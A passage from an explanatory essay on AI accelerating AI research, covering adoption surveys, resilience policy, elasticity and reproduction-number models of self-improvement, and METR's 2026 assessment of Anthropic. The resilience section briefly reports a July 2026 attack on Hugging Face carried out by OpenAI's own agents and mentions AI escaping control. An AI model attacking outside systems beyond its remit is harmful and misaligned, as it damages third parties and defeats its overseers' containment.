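| Instantly, and people drop half of the other steps | 0 + 5 = 5 | 20 times |

The first two rows support Thorstad's argument. The other two show that the law assumes nobody changes the job. Suppose the company spent five of those days on a committee meeting to decide whether an experiment was worth its cost. If AI makes the experiment nearly free, the company can cancel the meeting.

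Running jobs side by side also helps. A company that starts ten such jobs at once still waits ten days for the first result, but then gets all ten together. This is much more useful when the projects are independent than when each depends on the last. It doesn't help at all if one overworked person has to approve every project.

Electrification supports both sides of the argument, because its large gains came from reorganising factories, but that took decades. AI companies can probably change their software and meetings faster than a manufacturer could rebuild a mill, but reorganising can't shorten a long training run unless smaller runs are good enough substitutes.

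Research may speed up a great deal even if nobody removes a bottleneck. A fixed limit of ten times the ordinary pace would rule out endless acceleration, and so refute the hypothesis Thorstad criticises, but it would still allow ten years of ordinary research in one year.

### Adoption outside the AI companies

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, the best American data came from an August 2024 survey. It found that 40 per cent of adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. Most used it rarely, so AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

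The 2025 guide stressed that making a product available is not the same as diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

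Newer figures show faster change from a low base. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large rotating sample of firms whether they have recently used AI in their business. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes had risen from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months. If that pace continued, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. But the survey gives a small shop the same weight as a large employer, and it counts a firm that tried AI once the same as one that has reorganised its work around it.

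McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) covers deeper use of AI and relies on what people report about their own companies. Among companies with revenue above a billion dollars, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, which is a quick rise for large organisations. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This pattern resembles the history of electrification, when firms installed the technology before they learned how to profit from it. It also fits the simpler explanation that the products aren't yet good enough.

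These surveys are little guide to how fast AI research can go, because an AI company is about the easiest place to adopt AI. Its staff are programmers who already work on computers, most failed experiments cost only money, and no regulator has to approve a new training method. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, highlighted an OpenAI chart showing that its researchers' use of coding agents has risen sharply this year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast in February that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. This could happen even if hospitals kept adopting AI at their present pace.

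Slow adoption outside AI companies still affects their income. They buy chips partly with sales revenue and partly with money from investors who expect sales, and both will eventually run short if customers can't turn AI into profit. That could leave the feedback loop without enough chips, but only after some years, and a fast enough loop might not need that long.

The view can also be hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to move towards it because a new model disappointed them, or away from it because of a breakthrough, since their forecast is about effects on society. They suggest watching the adoption of new AI applications. Narayanan has apparently offered another possible test. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out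 of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Agents can now complete hours of programming without help, but whether any product passes that test depends on how many errors a user should have to put up with.

### Resilience

Policies designed for superintelligence are meant to keep powerful AI in few hands so that governments can monitor whoever has it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and think it would usually make society less safe. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

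They use phishing, or fraud by email, to explain why. An attacker might ask a model to write a persuasive message to an employee, and so might an honest marketing department. The model can't distinguish the two requests, because the harm lies in how the attacker plans to use the message. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message or what tools they used. Similarly, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders whether or not a customer had help from AI.

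The conflict with the superintelligence view is sharpest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If AI is normal technology, open models spread defensive tools and keep a few companies from dominating the market, but if an AI might escape control, releasing it to everyone is reckless. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think compromise is possible here, though they list many policies that would help in either case, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and compulsory reports of serious incidents.

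The journalist Derek Thompson called Kapoor and Narayanan's essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, and then asked in May 2026 what would follow if it was wrong. He agreed that the labour market would change slowly but thought that cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They granted that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, rather than on slow diffusion.

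Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can gain more than attackers, given enough investment. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them to fix their own systems, to which they have better access than attackers do. The transition was still painful, and for a time teenagers could knock major websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at serious risk in the next transition. They argue that restricting models would gain a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They see no equivalent in AI to enriched uranium, the physical bottleneck that helped nuclear controls.

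They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The second test suits cases in which a criminal misuses someone else's product. It doesn't suit the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face well, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out and no outside criminal or customer was involved. A rule about how companies test their agents would have burdened the party responsible. The attack also counts against the claim in their 2025 essay that risks arise primarily when people deploy AI, rather than while they develop it. Advocates of resilience would say that better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, but better containment at OpenAI might have stopped them too.

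Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with an order. If AI's abilities grow faster than hospitals and utilities can repair their systems, a delay of a few months becomes more valuable. In the 2025 essay, they advised governments to promote open models cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. Although a government can withdraw a subsidy or rewrite a rule, it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

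## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Discoveries get harder once researchers have used up the easy ones, as in Thorstad's fishing pond, but better AI makes research more productive, as in Yudkowsky's reactor. Economists had a standard model in which ideas get harder to find, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues extended it to include AI that helps with the research. In their model, whether gains compound depends on a single number, which nobody can yet measure well.

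### When growth fades and when it accelerates

The economist Charles Jones published the original model in 1995. In the version for AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same ability with half the training compute. How fast A rises depends on how much research people do and on how high A already is. Past discoveries can speed up further progress by giving researchers better tools, but they can also slow it by leaving the harder problems.

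Suppose A is 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been and the number of researchers hasn't changed. If their yearly addition to A is now 0.7 per cent larger, the elasticity is 0.7. Because A itself is 1 per cent higher, that addition is a slightly smaller fraction of A, so percentage growth has slowed. With an elasticity of exactly 1, percentage growth stays constant. Above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining, because percentage growth speeds up as A rises even if nobody hires another researcher or buys another chip.

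The simplest equation that behaves like this is

rate of increase in A = A^E

where E is the elasticity. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^(E − 1), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(E − 1). In the table, A starts at 1 and time is in years.

| | E = 0.7 | E = 1 | E = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one doubling of A on its growth rate | × 0.81 | × 1 | × 1.23 |
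| Time to the first doubling | 9.2 months | 8.3 months | 7.5 months |
| A after 1 year | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| A after 2 years | 4.8 | 7.4 | 21 |
| A after 3 years | 8.5 | 20 | about 2,150 |
| A after 3 years and 4 months | 10 | 28 | infinite |

When E is 1.3, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.3 years. (Christiano's imaginary doubling times of twelve, six and three months correspond to an E of 2.)

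The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. After a year, A is less than 1.4 times as high when E is 1.3 as when it is 0.7, and estimates of algorithmic progress easily differ by more than that. When E is 0.7, the continuously compounded growth rate falls from 100 to 25 per cent a year over ten years, but A still rises a hundredfold. A loop that fails the test for self-sustaining acceleration could therefore still produce very capable AI.

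The equation must stop applying at some point, because E can stay constant only if there is always another discovery to make and no step takes a fixed amount of time. Training runs take weeks, chips need electricity, and every algorithm needs some computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the elasticity as changing over time. An E above 1 means that growth is speeding up now, but E may drop below 1 later.

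Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to chipmaking, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers. Studies of past software and AI algorithms also find elasticities below 1 when they count only the effect of earlier discoveries on later ones.

### What AI adds to the loop

If AI helps with research, the core feedback loop gives algorithmic efficiency a second way to affect its own growth, through the capability of the next model. To get the strength of this loop, one multiplies the elasticities of its steps and then adds the result to the direct effect in Jones's model:

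total elasticity = direct effect of A on research + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on research)

For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.2, a 1 per cent rise in A makes the next model 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up improvements to A by 1.2 per cent. The AI loop then contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the total is 0.8. AI contributes most of that total, but growth still fades. If a better model took over more of the research, so that a 1 per cent rise in capability sped up improvements to A by 2 per cent instead of 1.2, the total would rise to 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

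Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance describes the same two opposing effects. Elasticities have the advantage that companies could measure them, at least in principle.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks. Across past models, each extra point has been associated with about 15 per cent more training compute. They assume that a 15 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as 15 per cent more compute, so it also adds about one point.

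The answer also depends on how quickly research gets harder. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, but only because research effort, which includes both staff and computing power, has grown just as fast. If that relationship holds, then after a 15 per cent gain in efficiency it takes 15 per cent more effort to maintain the same percentage growth. Growth will slow unless a model that scores one point higher supplies all of this extra effort or the company adds people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if the switch had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

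There is very little evidence on how much each point adds to productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies couldn't show that AI sped up engineers. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. From this, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

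The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The threshold of 15 per cent assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold when researchers count every stage of training. A tenfold gain would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort were growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the threshold would be about 23 per cent.

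The estimate of 9 per cent per point has other problems. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Staff also gave the fourfold figure for their use of Claude at the time of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap to a different model. And a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity raises research effort less than fourfold, because they still need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments counted equally and the supply of experiments stayed fixed, research effort would only double, which comes to about 4 per cent per point.

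Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, based his estimate on the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a line of code is worth as much as before, all of his economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. A twofold gain over 16 points would again be about 4 per cent per point, so his result is consistent with Anthropic's survey but does not confirm it.

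Averaging over the whole period may also hide a recent rise in the gain from each point. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times. Each early point would then have added about 5 per cent, and each later one about 13 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect some such increase, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

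In their note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Nobody appears to have redone the calculation since METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026. That assessment found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

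Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the new assessment to work out how much faster researchers must have become. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. She reasons that capability grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. If each had contributed half of the growth and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

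Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas then run out faster, so the gain in labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported informally.

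Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Yet a tenfold gain in labour doesn't by itself meet the economists' condition. If experiments count for half, as she assumes, the gain raises research effort about 3.2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 7 per cent per point, and the figure is probably lower because Anthropic's newer internal models have probably gained more than 16 points. But this is again an average, and the latest points may have contributed much more than the early ones. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure how much the newest model adds over the one just before it.

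### What could hold the loop back

The effect of capability on research can fall even while models keep improving, for example because people may have to supply the judgement. Cunningham and colleagues describe how METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, as human volunteers do in an open project called NanoGPT. Interviews with these volunteers suggested that human labour costs about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent of speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their gains levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. This was a single run, so the exact point where the gains levelled off may not mean much.

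One explanation is that the agents quickly find the easy improvements and can't find harder ones, so adding more agents doesn't help. This also weakens a separate feedback loop, in which AI finds ways to run AI more efficiently, so that the same chips can support more AI researchers. Gains from that loop would add to the total elasticity, and could in principle push it above 1, but only if the additional researchers had something useful to find. A better model might find harder improvements, but the experiment doesn't show how much harder.

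Experiments could be a tighter constraint than judgement. About 90 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on work other than final training runs, most of it experiments. How much this limits progress depends on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. The following invented example gives labour and experiments equal weight at the start and keeps the compute for experiments fixed.

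| AI multiplies research labour by | Research speed if thinking can replace many experiments (elasticity of substitution 2) | In the middle case (1) | If thinking can replace few experiments (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | × 4.3 | × 3.2 | × 1.8 |
| 100 | × 30 | × 10 | × 1.98 |
| 1,000 | × 266 | × 32 | × 2.00 |

If thinking can replace few experiments, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could only double the pace.

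Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Labour seemed able to replace compute when they measured the total compute available for research, but when they measured how many experiments at the scale of the leading models that compute could support, labour and experiments seemed to be needed together. Cunningham's paper, which they both co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. Much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or must run bigger ones as the models grow. A company could find out by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute, but that would be expensive.

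The same uncertainty affects the case for a software explosion. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI did all the research. They used historical data to estimate how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If AI researchers run on this software, doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of research brings more than one doubling of efficiency. Eth and Davidson concluded that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

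The corresponding figure in Cunningham's calibration is 1, exactly on the border. The need for experiments raises the requirement. If research depends 55 per cent on labour and 45 per cent on a fixed supply of experiments, doubling labour is worth only 0.55 of a doubling in research effort, so each doubling of effort would have to bring at least 1.8 doublings of efficiency. Better algorithms can also let the same resources support more experiments, which would lower the requirement.

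Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used the same 55–45 split, which he took from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. On that split, ten times as much labour makes research about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays fixed and ten times as fast if compute grows to match. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. METR had tentatively credited AI with perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli calculated that AI's share falls below half once this extra compute is counted separately. If he is right, much of the acceleration depends on buying more compute, and limits on research compute would slow it.

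Good training data may also run short. Some researchers believe that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, and filtering text more carefully seems to help only once. But companies also train models on automatically scored practice tasks, and AI could probably learn to write more of them. Other researchers find that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage wouldn't stop the loop.

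Finally, better algorithms may need larger training runs to be of much use. For language models, one study estimated annual gains in algorithmic efficiency at 1.5 times for small training runs and 2.5 times for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

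The authors doubt that the real limit is so rigid. Companies have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as universities already do. The two METR co-authors think none of the bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it. CNA reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic also found no convincing sign of a bottleneck serious enough to slow progress over the next year. That is reassuring to a company planning its next model, but it doesn't settle what would happen after several years of acceleration.

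### Why an acceleration might be narrow or brief

The feedback loop requires AI that is good at finding better algorithms, but not AI that is good at running a hospital. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better algorithms can raise both narrow and broad capability, but only narrow capability helps find more of them.

AI research could speed up while growth in broad ability slows down. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 50 per cent in the first year, 75 per cent in the second and 112 per cent in the third, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises broad ability by 0.4 per cent in the first year, 0.2 per cent in the second and 0.1 per cent in the third. Broad ability then grows by 20 per cent, 15 per cent and 11 per cent.

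AI could improve faster in some fields than in others because a computer can quickly check whether a change makes training faster, but finding out whether a business strategy or a treatment worked takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in fields like software, mathematics and games, where AI can check its own answers. They can imagine AI solving famous mathematical problems and finding new materials while messier fields advance slowly. Benchmarks also tend to use questions with easily checked answers, so even a rapid rise in the Epoch index might mostly reflect progress in a narrow set of fields.

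Faster progress in one narrow area could still spread to others. For instance, an AI that was only trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover how models can learn from a few examples and keep learning while they work, which would be useful almost everywhere. But someone who believes that self-improvement would lead to dominance needs a separate reason to expect this spread.

Acceleration can also be brief because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model costs 100, split equally between a step that AI can make cheaper and one that it can't. If AI keeps halving the cost of the first step, the total falls to 75, then to 62.5 and then to about 56, but never below 50. The gains in overall efficiency shrink from 33 per cent to 20 and then to 11. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to costs instead of working time.

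Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. Some spurts end even sooner because little improvement is possible. If the code that controls a chip already runs it at half its theoretical speed, perfect code could only double that speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot. A new spurt could begin if AI learned to improve the part that had been limiting progress, so progress might look uneven even if it was fast on average.

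### When revenue buys the next chips

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of compute, but a company with better models can sell more and spend the revenue on chips and data. That spending could speed up AI progress even if algorithmic improvements alone no longer did much to make further ones easier, though this doesn't count as self-sustaining acceleration.

This loop can run at a single company without any change in the wider economy. Revenue at AI companies has been roughly tripling each year. But much of the money still comes from investors, and the loop could weaken quickly if they lost confidence, or if nobody would let the companies build data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

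Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model the same loop across the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and summarise the model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In their model, AI does some of the work in every sector, including research. Output rises, people invest part of it in more computing power, and the additional AI workers raise output again. Growth becomes explosive if a dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output.

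In their calculation, explosive growth begins once AI does 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. At 8 per cent, AI doubles the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished more slowly in chip research than in other fields.

The 13 per cent figure is low because the model lets unlimited AI work make up for the tasks that only people can do. In an economy with bottlenecks, more AI workers would add less and less, and growth would trail off. Davidson and colleagues think these bottlenecks are important, but that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. Their estimates of timing are equally sensitive to the assumptions. Close to the threshold, explosive growth could take many decades to become dramatic.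 In another rough calculation that ignores bottlenecks, full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years.

The 13 per cent is therefore a poor forecast, but the model is still useful because it shows that if chip research and production also speed up, as in a full-stack explosion, a shortage of compute might only delay an acceleration that began in software.

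### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research, which compares the boost that a small improvement gives to later research with the increase in difficulty it leaves behind:

reproduction number = (potential boost to later research × share of it that gets through) ÷ increase in difficulty

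Suppose a small improvement could make later research 30 per cent more productive, but half of this gain is lost because people can't review or test everything AI produces. If further progress also becomes 20 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, and the effect dies away over later rounds. With better testing, four-fifths of the gain might be kept, even if the AI were no cleverer. The number would then be 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2, and the effect would grow.

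Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related condition. In the simplest case the two conditions are equivalent, because the total elasticity and the reproduction number pass 1 at the same point. The earlier example had a direct effect of 0.2, so a rise in A made percentage growth harder to maintain by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The AI loop contributed 0.6, so the reproduction number is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, which is also 0.75. Raising the loop's contribution to 1 took the total elasticity to 1.2 and would take the reproduction number to 1.25.

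On this account, no particular level of intelligence sets off an explosion. Yudkowsky had expected a threshold somewhere below the level of a sped-up John von Neumann. In Burtsev's model, a fairly weak AI could set off compounding growth in an organisation that used it well, while a much stronger one might not if the organisation wasted most of the AI's work.

The model also covers several companies that learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, but each also gains 0.4 from improvements at the other. For the pair, the number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so progress compounds even though it wouldn't at either company alone. If improvements flowed only from the first company to the second, the number would be 0.7. This supports Hanson's argument that a project which cuts itself off to protect its secrets may lose what makes progress fast. The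 argument wouldn't apply to a company whose own number was already above 1.

The shorter the time between generations of AI, the sooner compounding becomes visible. A small advantage can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each generation. If that number is 1.5, the advantage can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year with a new generation every six months, or about 130-fold with a new generation every month. A compulsory wait before a new model may work on its successors, like the one Amodei proposed, therefore slows compounding but doesn't stop it.

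Burtsev also shows how compounding could end. In his example, difficulty rises from 2 at today's level of capability to 4 halfway to the limit of present methods and 10 at four-fifths of the way. If the boost to research stayed at 5, a figure chosen here for illustration, the reproduction number would fall from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.5. Burtsev places human-level AI at the halfway point and superintelligence at four-fifths, so growth would still be compounding when AI reached human level but would stop compounding before it reached superintelligence. Those positions are also illustrative, and a major new method could move the limit further away.

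In this model, adding researchers and chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company could therefore make very fast progress while each gain helped a little less than the last, or have a reproduction number above 1 while progress still looked ordinary. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a steep rise in benchmark scores. They would have to measure, over several generations, how much each new model adds to research and how much harder the remaining problems have become.

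## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

AI companies hold most of the evidence on how much each new model adds to research. Anthropic let METR staff examine a large part of its own evidence from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the change. The conclusion covers only tasks where it is clear in advance what counts as success.

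### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, and records of how much more efficient the company's training methods had become. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and it took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

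In its main measurement, METR compared how fast scores for Anthropic's models rose on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that part of the later rise is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own record may be the better guide. The rest of the industry may also have sped up less.

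The 1.9 figure also depends on models that nobody outside the company can try. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he thinks these internal models rule out the view that the pace jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and was otherwise unchanged. The released models alone would leave that view open. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, the document on abilities and risks published with the model. METR said its own figure was higher because it had data from newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

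METR's overall judgement is less precise than its benchmark result. It estimated that the acceleration was around twofold, but would not be surprised if the true value were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is the opinion of a team whose members partly disagreed with one another, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. METR said the estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and made later progress look fast. It said the estimate may be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has at times understated the practical effect of better models.

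### How much of the change came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. But it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share had grown since.

One of those other causes may be a change in how companies used their compute. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, companies at first used little compute for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for finishing tasks, so they could increase it very quickly until it took up a sizeable share of the total. The post noted that the length of task AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, and forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning could not keep expanding that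 quickly. Such a shift could raise benchmark scores faster for a while even if total training compute grew no faster than before. METR had figures for each kind of training and may have been able to rule this out for recent months, but the public can't check, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80 per cent.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It conceded that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

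Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions also prevent the public from checking a finding that could impress investors, published two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes the timing and calls the report "commissioned" by Anthropic. That goes a little too far, since METR took no money and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic did invite METR in and decide what readers would see. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion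 that Congress subpoena the company.

Future assessments may be easier to check. The six METR employees inside Anthropic since mid-October work under a separate agreement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval and Anthropic can redact only limited areas, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture.

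Publishing all the evidence would not have settled the matter, though. METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together.

### Twelve times as productive

In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, staff who used the company's best unreleased model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

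METR called the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as a gain for the company. For example, a researcher who now makes twelve charts instead of one might honestly report a twelvefold gain, even if the extra charts weren't needed.

People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial of early-2025 tools, METR let experienced open-source programmers use AI for some tasks on their own projects and not for others. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet the programmers believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

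Anthropic had relied on its staff's opinions before. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case about automated research in February 2026 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had become too good for its tests of autonomy to be informative. In May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research might speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. By November, METR thought such a speedup was probably happening.

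### What AI could not yet do alone

The companies also publish figures on how much of their code AI writes. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says that AI generates half of Google's new code. These figures don't show who decided what the code should do, or whether it made much difference.

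Anthropic tried to measure responsibility more directly in a September post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the research, so a change in how they rate it could affect the trend.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028.

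In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that there are some signs it will soon contribute more on its own. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a July experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave AI agents two research questions from not-yet-published papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did not see the papers, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. The agents made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. The experiment covered only two questions, and Anthropic's newer internal models may do better.

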